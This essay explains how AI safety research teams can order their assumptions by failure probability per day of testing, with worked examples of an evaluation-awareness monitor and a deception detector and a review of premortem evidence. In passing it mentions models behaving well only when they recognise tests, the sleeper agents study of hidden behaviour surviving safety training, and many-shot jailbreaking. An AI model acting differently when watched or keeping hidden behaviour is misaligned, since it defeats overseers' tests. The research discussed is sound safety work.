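# Testing the Riskiest Assumption of an AI Safety Research Project First

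## What it means to test the riskiest assumption first

An assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for a research project to succeed. The riskiest assumption is the one with the highest chance of making the project fail per unit of time needed to test it. A team that tests this assumption first identifies it at the start and checks it with as little time and effort as it can, before assembling datasets or writing training code. If the assumption is false, the team loses a few days instead of a few months.

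The idea of testing the riskiest assumption first came to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, from both inside and outside the field. One source is research advice, notably Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which tells researchers to reduce their uncertainty as fast as they can. Another is project psychology, which contributed the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. Startup founders developed a related method, the riskiest assumption test, to check the least certain belief behind a product before building it.

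### From idea to paper

Empirical safety projects mostly run experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose a team worries that models behave well in safety tests only because they recognise the tests. The team wants to build a monitor that flags this recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The project begins with an idea, which may come from a mentor or from weeks of reading by the team, and then moves to a pilot. For the pilot, Ethan Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, recommends quick experiments that each take a day or less, followed by a short write-up that colleagues can criticise. Perez works at the AI company Anthropic and supervises many newcomers to the field, so his advice describes a common way of working.

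If the pilot looks good, the team builds the infrastructure needed to run its experiments, which includes datasets, training code, evaluation pipelines and platforms. For the monitor, that could mean several thousand labelled prompts (some tests, some ordinary requests), code that runs a model on all of them and stores its internal activity, and scripts that train and score the monitor. The main experiments follow. Perez calls this the execution phase and says it takes the "vast majority of the time on a project". He tries to keep each run under about 16 hours, so that a run started in the evening gives results the next morning. Writing the paper then takes another two to four weeks or more, partly because drafting it shows the team which experiments it still has to do.

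Neel Nanda (2025), in *How I think about my research process*, divides the same work by what the researcher is trying to learn. Nanda leads a team in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. After choosing a problem, he explores it only to gain information, then tests specific hypotheses, and then distils the findings into claims that a sceptic would accept. He finds that junior researchers often get stuck early because they think they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring. This limits how early a team can look for its riskiest assumption, because it first needs to know roughly what it is going to claim.

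LASR Labs, a London training programme for AI safety researchers, puts people in teams of three or four for 13 weeks. They spend one week assessing possible projects and the other twelve getting from the chosen question to a submitted paper. If writing takes four weeks, eight remain for experiments. A team that spends three of those on a dataset and a pipeline before discovering that its model never shows the behaviour in question has used more than a third of its experimental time, or about ten person-weeks.

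Building has traditionally taken most of researchers' time. In 2024, for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories how they worked. They regarded hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, and said coding and debugging took much longer. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single model component.

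Coding agents have since changed those proportions, though nobody knows quite how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, but notes that its computing power had grown too. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both estimates deserve some doubt, since participants in an earlier METR study overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points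 on average.

The gap between speed and value matters more here than either number. METR suspects that people use the tools for extra tasks that are now quick to do but were never worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs. When code is quick to write, a team loses less by building on a false assumption, but it is also more tempted to build things it doesn't need. Faster coding also does little for the parts of a project that wait on computers or on human judgment. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes one research agenda that moved from toy models to real ones, after which jobs that had taken under an hour took more than three and the results became harder to interpret. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that execution is no longer the main bottleneck in alignment research.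 He thinks the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging which questions matter. That is one researcher's forecast and assessment, but if he is even partly right, choosing what to check first has become a larger share of the job.

### What a project takes for granted

A project like the monitor depends on dozens of assumptions, most of them safe. The risky ones tend to fall into four kinds.

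One such assumption is that the behaviour exists in models the team can get hold of. A monitor for evaluation awareness has nothing to detect in a model that never notices it is being tested. This is often the assumption that takes the least work to check. Perez suggests sending 10 to 100 messages to various models and reading the replies. In an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, he recounts starting his own work on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it) in roughly this way. He wondered whether models would respond to a certain question in an interesting way, tried it, and only then had a clear idea of how to study the topic. Results can change from one generation of models to the next, so a behaviour that was absent from last year's model may be worth checking for again.

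Another assumption is that the team can measure the behaviour. A model may say in one run that it suspects a test and say nothing in the next, though it may still have noticed. A measurement can also be easy to get but mean little. For example, preference models score a response by how much people would be expected to like it. Their training only makes scores comparable for the same prompt, so a single score has no clear interpretation by itself, as Perez warns. A project that compared raw scores across different prompts could spend months producing graphs with no clear meaning.

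To be worth having, a new method also has to outperform a baseline, which is a simple or off-the-shelf alternative. If the team trains its monitor on a model's internal activity, an obvious baseline is to give the transcript to a second model and ask whether the first one seems to have noticed the test, which takes an afternoon. Steinhardt says that complicated methods often do worse than simple baselines, and Nanda counts "beautiful methods that lose to dumb baselines" among the normal disappointments of research. Neither gives a rate, but both are experienced researchers describing what they see repeatedly, which is reason enough to check early. A project that only documents a behaviour, without proposing a method, may not depend on beating a baseline.

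Finally, the result has to bear on the safety goal. The monitor could exist, work and beat its baseline, and still respond only to prompts that look like exam questions, when the original worry was about models that pick up on subtle cues. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, a list of criteria used by the researcher Dane Sherburn, includes two checks for this: whether you can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI, and whether any of the results you can imagine would change your mind. These questions can be hard to answer for a whole research programme too. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models and turned to work tied to proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly.

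Sometimes researchers have to test an assumption about relevance by thinking rather than by running an experiment. Perez gives the example of research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Researchers are often unsure what would be worth demonstrating, and an experiment can't settle that. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which model organisms to build, a short time compared with a large training project. Perez says this is partly how the team arrived at its "sleeper agents" study, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

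### The easy parts first

Most people start a project with the parts they already know how to do. They complete its components in order from easiest to hardest, which Steinhardt calls the naive strategy and used to follow by default. This feels productive, and the easy parts seem like preparation for the hard ones.

He says he would often finish all the easy parts, reach the hard part, and meet a fundamental obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan. For instance, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, and then realise that it was too inflexible for any realistic use. He could not save the earlier work by replacing only the hard part, because the obstacle required a new structure and the finished pieces were built for the old one.

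Astro Teller, who runs X, the "moonshot" laboratory, gives a cruder illustration of the same mistake in *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016). He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Some people will rush to build the pedestal first. Teller's explanation is that the boss will eventually ask for a status update, and a good pedestal is easier to present than a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach. In a safety project, the pedestal is usually infrastructure, such as a clean repository or a large dataset. These look like progress at a weekly meeting even if the model doesn't show the behaviour the project is meant to study.

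Steinhardt uses "de-risking" to mean finding out with little effort whether a part of a project is feasible, without completing that part. This helps when a tedious step seems to have to come first regardless of its risk, such as preparing a dataset before training a model on it. Instead of preparing the full dataset, he suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading several by hand and computing some summary statistics. This won't prove that the dataset is suitable, but it can quickly reveal problems that rule it out.

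John Hughes and Ethan Perez (2025), in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, apply this by splitting research into two modes. A project normally starts in "de-risk mode", with rough code in a notebook and little documentation, and moves to "extended project mode", with tested pipelines and code review, once the idea looks feasible. Perez does about 75% of his work in the first mode. He used a notebook of about 50 lines to de-risk many-shot jailbreaking, a technique that gets past a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The 75% figure is compatible with his remark that execution takes up most of a project, because a researcher can be well into execution and still be answering quick questions in a notebook. Nanda adds in a comment on the post that interpretability projects often stay in de-risk mode almost from start to finish, because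 their experiments may take minutes or even seconds.

It sometimes makes sense to build infrastructure first. Hughes and Perez make an exception for projects that need a lot of it from the start, or that someone has already de-risked. Steinhardt sees a trade-off in when to build tools. Building a tool early speeds up all the work that follows, but waiting gives researchers a better idea of what it should do.

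Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, and that afterwards he completed one project every four months on average. He expects it to at least double the productivity of anyone who doesn't already work in a similar way. The evidence is one person's uncontrolled self-report. He says that other changes also contributed but doesn't separate their effects, and people tend to get faster at research with practice anyway. His experience makes the approach worth trying, but I would not put any weight on his estimate that it doubles productivity. It is also unclear how widely the approach applies. His examples come mainly from machine learning and mathematics, and one commenter on Perez's tips doubted that the approach suits empirical deep learning, where a failed attempt rarely refutes the idea behind it.

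### Riskiest is not the same as hardest

"Do the riskiest part first" is more accurate advice than "do the hard part first", because, as Steinhardt points out, our sense of difficulty mixes the chance that a task fails with the time it takes. He compares a tricky calculation, of a kind he has done many times and expects to finish in a few days, with a much shorter task that he has never tried. Although the calculation is harder, he should do the short task first because it is more likely to run into an unforeseen problem, and if it fails, he avoids spending days on the calculation. In the monitor project, labelling thousands of prompts by hand is hard work but carries almost no risk.

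The most important assumption may not be risky. The monitor cannot work without access to the model's internal activity, but if the team uses a model whose weights anyone can download, it is practically certain to have that access and does not need to test the assumption. An assumption's importance is how much the team would lose if it were false, and its risk also depends on how likely it is to be false.

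Researchers' interest is probably the most misleading guide to what to test first, because it is what drew them to the project. They may most want to know how a model represents the fact that it is in a test. But the monitor has no practical advantage if a second model reading the transcript catches every case the monitor catches. The project's riskiest assumption may well be that the monitor catches cases the second model misses, and checking this takes one dull afternoon. Time also matters, so a doubtful claim that takes six months to test can rank below a somewhat safer one that takes an hour. The ordering rule makes that trade-off explicit.

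## How to work out which assumption to test first

To order its assumptions, a team needs to estimate how much work each one takes to test, usually in days, and how likely each one is to be false. Consider a project that depends on two assumptions. Let c₁ be the work needed to test assumption 1 and q₁ the probability that it is false, and define c₂ and q₂ the same way for assumption 2. Suppose for now that the tests are always correct, that their results are independent, and that the team stops work as soon as an assumption fails.

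If the team starts with assumption 1, it pays c₁ whatever happens. It pays c₂ only if assumption 1 holds, which has a probability of 1 − q₁. The expected cost, meaning the average over many projects like this one, is

c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ = c₁ + c₂ − q₁c₂

If it starts with assumption 2, the expected cost is

c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁ = c₁ + c₂ − q₂c₁

Both lines take the total time for both tests and subtract the time the team expects to save by skipping one of them. Starting with assumption 1 takes less time on average when q₁c₂ > q₂c₁, or, dividing both sides by c₁c₂, when q₁/c₁ > q₂/c₂. So the team should start with the assumption that has the higher failure probability per day of testing, which is what "riskiest" means here.

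The same comparison gives the best order for a longer list. Swapping two adjacent tests doesn't change the expected cost of the tests before them. It doesn't change the expected cost of the tests after them either, because the team reaches those only if both tests pass, and the chance of that is the same in either order. Only the expected cost of the pair changes, so the calculation above applies. Any list that isn't sorted by q/c has two adjacent tests in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeated swaps can sort any list without ever raising the expected cost, so no order beats the sorted one.

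A researcher can find the best order for ten tasks with ten divisions and a sort. Steinhardt is too pessimistic on this point. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he says his version of this calculation quickly becomes intractable with more than two tasks, since a researcher would have to compare all K! orders of K tasks, or 3,628,800 orders for ten tasks.

Operations researchers have known this for more than sixty years, as the least-cost testing sequence problem. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) describes a version in which a factory item must pass every test at final inspection and the inspector stops at the first failure. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces the ratio rule to Mitten and Boothroyd, who each published it in 1960, and to Kadane, who published it in 1969, all in different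 contexts. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, instead credits a 1972 paper by Butterworth. Project planners were slower to consider that a stage might fail. According to *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (2008), planning research had typically produced schedules only for the case in which the project succeeds.

### Steinhardt's two methods

Steinhardt offers two ways to measure how informative a task is per unit of time, and in one of his examples they rank two tasks differently. The easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

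In his method of expected time saved, the researcher multiplies the chance that the first task fails by the time that failure would save. Doing the easy task first gives a 10% chance of avoiding 240 minutes of work, which saves 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first gives a 60% chance of avoiding 30 minutes, which saves 18. So the easy task should go first. This is equivalent to the q/c rule, which also puts the easy task first because its failure probability per hour of work is 0.2, compared with 0.15 for the hard task. The expected total time is 246 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first.

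His failure-rate method assumes that the researcher can discover a failure at any moment during the task, with the same chance in every minute that remains. If failures arrive at a rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without one is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to the success probability p and solving gives

λ = −ln(p)/t

This is 0.105/0.5, or about 0.21 per hour, for the easy task and 0.916/4, or about 0.23 per hour, for the hard task. The hard task should now go first, but only by a small margin.

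The two calculations give different answers because they differ in when the researcher discovers a failure. In the time-saved calculation, the hard task takes its full four hours even if it fails. In the failure-rate calculation, it often fails early and the researcher stops there, so it takes about 157 minutes on average instead of 240. The easy task rarely fails, so its average only drops from 30 minutes to about 28. Dividing each task's failure probability by its shorter average time gives exactly its failure rate. Steinhardt's second method is therefore the q/c rule again, with c as the time the researcher expects to spend when quitting partway through is possible.

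Which version fits depends on when the test would reveal a failure. A comparison between two detectors usually reveals it at the end, when the scores come in. Someone reading through a dataset by hand may see within the first hour that the labels are nonsense. When failure is unlikely, the choice of version makes almost no difference, because −ln(p) is close to q. A 10% chance of failure counts as 0.105 instead of 0.1. A 90% chance counts as 2.3 instead of 0.9, so the failure-rate method moves very doubtful tasks further up the list. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. In his example, the wrong choice adds six minutes in one version and less than two in the other.

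The order matters far more when one task is both shorter and less likely to succeed. In Steinhardt's example, the familiar calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while the untried task takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the untried task reduces the expected total from 13.8 hours to 9.8, and both methods put it first.

### A deception detector with invented numbers

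Suppose a team wants to build a deception detector, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. The team has found a large dataset of transcripts that someone else labelled honest or deceptive. The numbers in this example are made up.

The project depends on three assumptions. The first is that the labels are valid, meaning that the transcripts marked as deceptive contain lies and not honest mistakes. Checking a sample takes 2 days, and the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the labels are bad. The second is that the detector beats a baseline, which is again a second model that reads the transcript. A rough comparison on a hundred transcripts that the team has checked by hand takes 5 days, and there is a 50% chance that the detector loses. The third is that the full training and evaluation pipeline works. Testing this takes 30 days because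 the team has to build the pipeline, and there is a 5% chance that it can't be made to work.

Dividing each test's probability of failure by the days it takes gives 0.2 for the labels, 0.1 for the baseline comparison and about 0.002 for the pipeline. The baseline comparison is the most likely to fail, but the labels go first because checking them takes less than half as long. The team always spends 2 days on the labels. It has a 60% chance of going on to the 5-day comparison, which adds 3 days on average, and a 30% chance of going on to the 30-day pipeline, which adds 9. The expected total is 14 days. With only three tests, we can check all six orders this way.

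| Order of tests | Expected days |
|---|---|
| Labels, baseline, pipeline | 14.0 |
| Baseline, labels, pipeline | 15.0 |
| Baseline, pipeline, labels | 21.0 |
| Labels, pipeline, baseline | 22.9 |
| Pipeline, labels, baseline | 34.8 |
| Pipeline, baseline, labels | 35.7 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from where the pipeline falls in the order. When it is last, swapping the other two tests changes the total by only one day. A team that doesn't want to do the arithmetic could get most of the benefit by asking only whether it is about to build something large before testing a doubt it could resolve quickly.

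The order changes only how much work the team does on projects that fail, which averages about 5 days in the best order and 35 in the worst. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 28.5%, in every row, and a successful project takes all 37 days of work in any order.

Steinhardt guesses that sorting tasks by failure rate should make research two to three times as efficient. Here, a team that chose among the six orders at random would spend 23.9 days on average, or 1.7 times the minimum. The worst order takes about 2.5 times as long as the best, which is within Steinhardt's range, but few teams would pick the worst order. The ratio also depends heavily on the project. If every test took the same time and had the same chance of failing, the order wouldn't matter.

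A good order can also make a doubtful project worth trying. In *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues study research projects that bring in a payoff only if they succeed. They show that when every part has to succeed and the parts can be done in any order, the team should sort them by the ratio, or not start if the expected profit is negative. Sorted this way, the detector project takes an expected 14 days and has a 28.5% chance of success, so it is worth starting if success would be worth more than about 49 days of the team's work. In the worst order, success would have to be worth about 125 days. This fits Steinhardt's view that ruling things out early should let researchers take on ideas that probably won't work, rather than push them towards safe ones.

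### When the team can replace what failed

So far we have supposed that a false assumption always ends the project, but the team can often find a way around it. If the labels turn out to be bad, the team may be able to relabel the transcripts or use a different dataset. The order of the tests should therefore depend on the chance that an assumption is false and has no workaround. To calculate this, the team should multiply q, the chance that the assumption is false, by the chance that there would then be no workaround.

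Suppose relabelling would save the detector project in three out of four cases where the labels are bad. The chance that bad labels end the project is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, which is 0.05 per day of checking. The baseline comparison scores 0.1 per day, so it should now go first. A workaround also takes time. If relabelling takes 10 days, a team that checks the labels first and fixes any problems immediately will spend an average of 24 days on the project. Starting with the baseline comparison reduces the average to 21.5 days, because half the time the team learns that the detector is no use before relabelling anything.

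If the team has already found that the labels are bad, it should still run the baseline comparison before relabelling, because the comparison takes less work and could make relabelling pointless. Coolen and colleagues give an example in which adapting to results beats following a fixed list. A project has two parts, and the team can attempt each with a method that costs 1 or a fallback that costs 3. Every attempt has a 50% chance of working, and the project earns 13 if both parts succeed. The best plan is to try the cheaper method on both parts, then use the fallback on the other part if only one works, and give up if neither does. This earns 3 on average after costs, against about 2.94 for the best fixed list. The gain is tiny, but in another of their examples no fixed list makes a profit, while a plan that adapts to the results earns 1.18.

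Researchers can easily overestimate their chance of finding a workaround, because the workaround may fail for the same reason as the original approach. Steinhardt mentions in a footnote that someone might try four datasets, find all four unsuitable and conclude that no suitable one exists. If each dataset had an independent 40% chance of being unsuitable, all four would be unsuitable less than 3% of the time. If instead the problem is equally likely to be hard, with 70% of datasets unsuitable, or easy, with only 10% unsuitable, the chance for a single dataset is still 40%, but the chance that all four are unsuitable rises to about 12%. In that case, after one dataset proves unsuitable, the chance that the next one is too rises from 40% to about 63%.

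*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) mathematically models a similar situation, in which a solver tries one approach after another without knowing whether the approaches are bad or the problem is hard. In the model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, returning would never be worthwhile. A team that has just lost its first dataset should therefore think it less likely that another will work, but one failure is weak evidence that the whole approach is hopeless.

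### Assumptions that fail together

Two assumptions can also be false for the same reason. Suppose the detector team adds a one-day check that the model tells the same lie when the team rewords the scenario. The team again puts the chance of failure at 40%. This check goes first, at 0.4 per day, and the label check appears to come next, at 0.2.

But a model that says false things because it is confused will probably fail both checks. It won't repeat the same falsehood, and labels that count its confusion as deception will be wrong. Suppose that in 100 projects like this one, both assumptions are false in 35, only the consistency assumption is false in 5, only the labels are bad in 5, and both assumptions hold in 55. Each assumption still fails in 40 projects. But among the 60 projects where the model passes the consistency check, the labels are bad in only 5, or about 8%. The label check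 is then worth 0.04 per day, less than the baseline comparison, so the baseline comparison should come second.

The team can deal with this by recalculating the ratios after each result. In this example the recalculation saves only about a third of a day, but the correlation has a larger effect on the team's view of the whole project. If the team treated the two assumptions as independent, it would multiply 0.6 by 0.6 and put the chance that both are true at 36%, when it is actually 55%. A long list of doubts can therefore make a project look hopeless even when most of them restate the same doubt.

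Recalculating doesn't always find the best order. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete when tests can depend on one another in any way, so no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. He also cites an algorithm whose expected cost is never more than four times the minimum. In *The pipelined set cover problem*, Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005) reach a similar conclusion about ordering possibly correlated filters in a database, and they analyse simple rules for choosing the order. Four times the minimum may be too much for a team with three months, but that is the worst case, and a team with five or six tests can compare the plausible orders directly.

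The ratio rule still holds under one kind of dependence, which makes it useful for debugging as well as planning. Suppose a pipeline has stopped working and the team knows that exactly one of its components is broken. The failures are not independent, since finding the broken component clears all the others. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows by the same swapping argument that finding the fault takes the least effort when the team checks components in order of their probability of being the broken one, divided by the effort of checking them.

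### Tests that need something built first

Sometimes the team can't yet test the most doubtful assumption. Suppose the detector must also generalise from one kind of lie to another, and the team thinks there is a 60% chance that it won't. The test itself takes a day, but it needs the 30-day pipeline.

The team should treat the pipeline and the generalisation test as one block, because the test can't run until the pipeline is done. The test has the highest ratio on the list, 0.6 per day, but the pipeline has one of the lowest, so ranking the steps separately would leave the most informative test until the end. The block fails if either step fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.4, or 62%. It takes 30 days plus a 95% chance of one more, or 30.95 expected days. Its ratio is therefore 0.02 per day, which puts it after the labels and the baseline, and the whole project takes 14.3 expected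 days.

The team can safely keep the two steps together because no other test belongs between them. If a test placed there has a lower ratio than the generalisation test, the team should move it after both steps. If its ratio is at least as high, it is also higher than the ratio for building the pipeline, so the team should move the test before both steps. This reasoning applies only when building the pipeline has the lower ratio of the two steps. If building has the higher ratio, the team would do it first anyway and can rank the two steps separately.

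The team can also use blocks to decide whether to build something temporary. Suppose it could write a throwaway script in 4 days that is good enough for the generalisation test, and is confident the script will work. The new block, made up of the script and the test, takes 5 days and has a 60% chance of failing, or 0.12 per day. It now goes between the labels and the baseline comparison, and the expected total falls from 14.3 days to 9.8. A successful project now takes 42 days instead of 38, because the team still has to build the full pipeline. The script saves time on average because only about one project in nine gets that far.

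If several tests need the same piece of infrastructure, the block can include more than one of them. An efficient method for finding the best order has existed since 1973 for cases where each test waits directly for at most one other step. *Optimal ordering of independent tests with precedence constraints* shows that the problem is NP-hard with arbitrary dependencies, so Steinhardt's worry about intractability applies to large projects of this kind. It hardly matters for small ones, because six tests have at most 720 orders and a short script can calculate the expected cost of each.

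### Working in parallel

The examples so far treat the team as one person, but a team of four could run several tests at once. Agnetis and colleagues show that this never lowers the expected total effort, because if one test fails, the team can skip any it hasn't started. In their model, the only reason to run tests at the same time is a deadline.

Many safety projects have deadlines, and running the test with the best ratio first can then greatly increase the expected cost. Agnetis and colleagues give an example with three tests, two rounds and at most two tests per round. With their free parameter set to 30, one test costs nothing and almost always passes, one costs 1 and almost always fails, and one costs 30 and almost always passes. The free test has the best ratio, but if the team runs only that test in the first round, it has to run the other two together in the second, and the expected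 cost is about 30. If the team starts with the test that almost always fails, the expected cost is 2. When a team has to do some things in parallel, it is better not to pair an expensive build with a test that is likely to cancel it.

### How wrong the estimates can be

A figure like a 40% chance that a dataset's labels are bad is a rough guess. Steinhardt calls the numbers in his examples "completely made up" and sorts his chances of success into rough buckets. He is better at estimating how long a task will take. After practice, his time estimates are off by about 30% on average, though sometimes by much more.

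For the detector, very rough estimates are good enough. Even if the pipeline were certain to fail, its ratio would be only 1/30, or 0.033 per day, which is still below the baseline comparison's 0.1, so it would stay last. If the baseline comparison were certain to fail, its ratio would only equal the label check's. The order changes only if the chance that the labels are bad is below 20%, in which case the baseline comparison should go first.

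A mistake of that kind adds little time. If the true figure for the labels is 10% but the team checks them first because it believes the figure is 40%, the two short tests take an expected 6.5 days instead of 6. The expected time lost by putting two neighbouring tests in the wrong order depends on the gap between q₁c₂ and q₂c₁. This gap shrinks to zero as the two ratios approach each other, so the mistakes that are easiest to make often waste the least time. If each ratio could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the team can trust the order of two tests whose ratios differ by more than a factor of nine. For closer pairs, it may as well start with the test that is easier to arrange.

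The dangerous error is to badly underestimate how long something takes to build. The team would build the pipeline before running the baseline comparison if they thought the pipeline would take less than half a day. Someone who expects a coding agent to write the whole thing in an afternoon could believably make that mistake. If the pipeline actually takes 30 days, this order raises the expected total from 14 days to 22.9. Steinhardt's average error of 30% would do no harm here, but an occasional very large error could.

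There is little research on how well the rule works when the estimates are bad. Ünlüyurt lists methods that allow for uncertain costs and probabilities as future work, and notes that few papers apply any of this theory to real data. For a related problem, where the result depends on how many tests pass and the probabilities are uncertain, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) constructs cases in which sorting by a similar ratio leads to a testing cost many times higher than that of a better order. This doesn't carry over to projects in which every assumption must hold, but it is a reason not to assume that sorting by a ratio always works well with bad estimates.

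Leaving an assumption off the list wastes more time than misjudging its probability. Suppose the detector team never thinks to question the labels. It compares the detector with the baseline and builds the pipeline before finding out whether the labels are any good. This raises the expected total from 14 days to 21, an increase of seven days, whereas a fourfold error in the probability added half a day.

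## Finding the assumption with a premortem

The ratio rule can only rank assumptions that somebody has written down. Important ones are easy to leave out, because a belief the whole plan depends on hardly feels like a claim anyone could check. The detector team chose its dataset because it came with labels, so the team is unlikely to question them.

Sometimes a person on the team has the doubt but keeps quiet. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) gives this reluctance to speak up during planning as one reason so many projects fail. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, helped devise the premortem to bring out such doubts before work starts.

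### The procedure

Once everyone knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a twelve-week research project, the leader might say that it is the final week and there is no paper. Team members then have to explain what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique they would say what might go wrong. The announcement counters overconfidence because nobody can insist that the plan will succeed. It also makes criticism less awkward, since anyone who finds a flaw is doing what the leader asked.

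For the next few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, without talking to the others. Klein especially wants the reasons people normally hold back as impolitic. In one session at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Writing alone prevents the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which groups brainstorming together produced fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming individually.

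The leader then goes round the room, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they keep going until the team has recorded every reason. Klein doesn't explain why the manager goes first, but a manager who opens with a flaw in the plan shows everyone else that they can do the same. In a safety project, the mentor who proposed the idea should probably go first, because junior members may be least willing to contradict the mentor.

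After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein describes a project to give military planners advanced algorithms for air campaigns. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, raised a fatal problem in the premortem. One algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers then revealed that they had already written a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

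### What the experiments measured

Klein supports the method with one experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He says it found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. According to Collins in *The premortem*, however, people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, and the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of clinics that help patients stop smoking, repeats Klein's version, reporting a 30% gain in accuracy.

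Klein calls the effect "prospective hindsight", which suggests that it comes from looking back on the event. Collins's summary emphasizes certainty instead. He contrasts an event that has happened with one that may happen, and these differ in both timing and certainty, so the contrast doesn't show how much each contributes. A team doesn't need to know this to use the method, because Klein's opening announcement presents the failure as both past and certain.

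*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) examined how premortems affect people's confidence in a plan. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition. The researchers attribute the initial drop to treating the failure as certain and concentrating on the reasons for it. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the students judged the plan on paper, so there was no outcome to check their ratings against. Klein was also evaluating his own method.

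Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Those who explained an imagined failure lost more confidence than those who explained an imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals but found no significant difference. An experiment that small could easily miss a real difference, but its result gives someone working alone no reason to skip the exercise.

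Confidence is also an awkward measure because it can change for reasons unrelated to the plan. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after getting their grades. The effect depended on both what the thoughts were and how easily they came to mind. A leader who asks each person for twelve reasons may therefore affect the team's confidence differently from one who asks for three, even if the plan is the same.

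*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of trials covered here, and the least favorable results. Its three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed reasons, while comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not make them any more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the findings may not carry over to a team with a shared plan. A research team can still make the same mistake by filling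 its list with reasons outside its control, such as "another laboratory published first".

Collins also describes an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016) that did assess the quality of the reasons. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both, and they proposed better changes to the plan.

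The torpedo scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also compare the lists with what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at naming the serious risks that people had missed at the time. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, although 101 people make only about twenty teams, all working on the same scenario.

*Premortem light* (2016) comes closest to measuring how premortems affect results. Forty-eight members of a university's officer training corps worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often, made fewer errors and took no longer overall.

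A research project can take months to fail, whereas a field challenge has a quick and obvious result. None of these experiments followed a research project to its end, so the evidence for using premortems in research is that they produce better lists of risks and reduce errors in short tasks. That may be enough to justify a one-hour session. With four people, the session takes about half a working day in total. Missing a doubt like the one about the detector's labels wasted seven days on average, so premortems save as much time as they take if one in fourteen catches such a doubt that would otherwise be missed.

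### A model with a hidden goal

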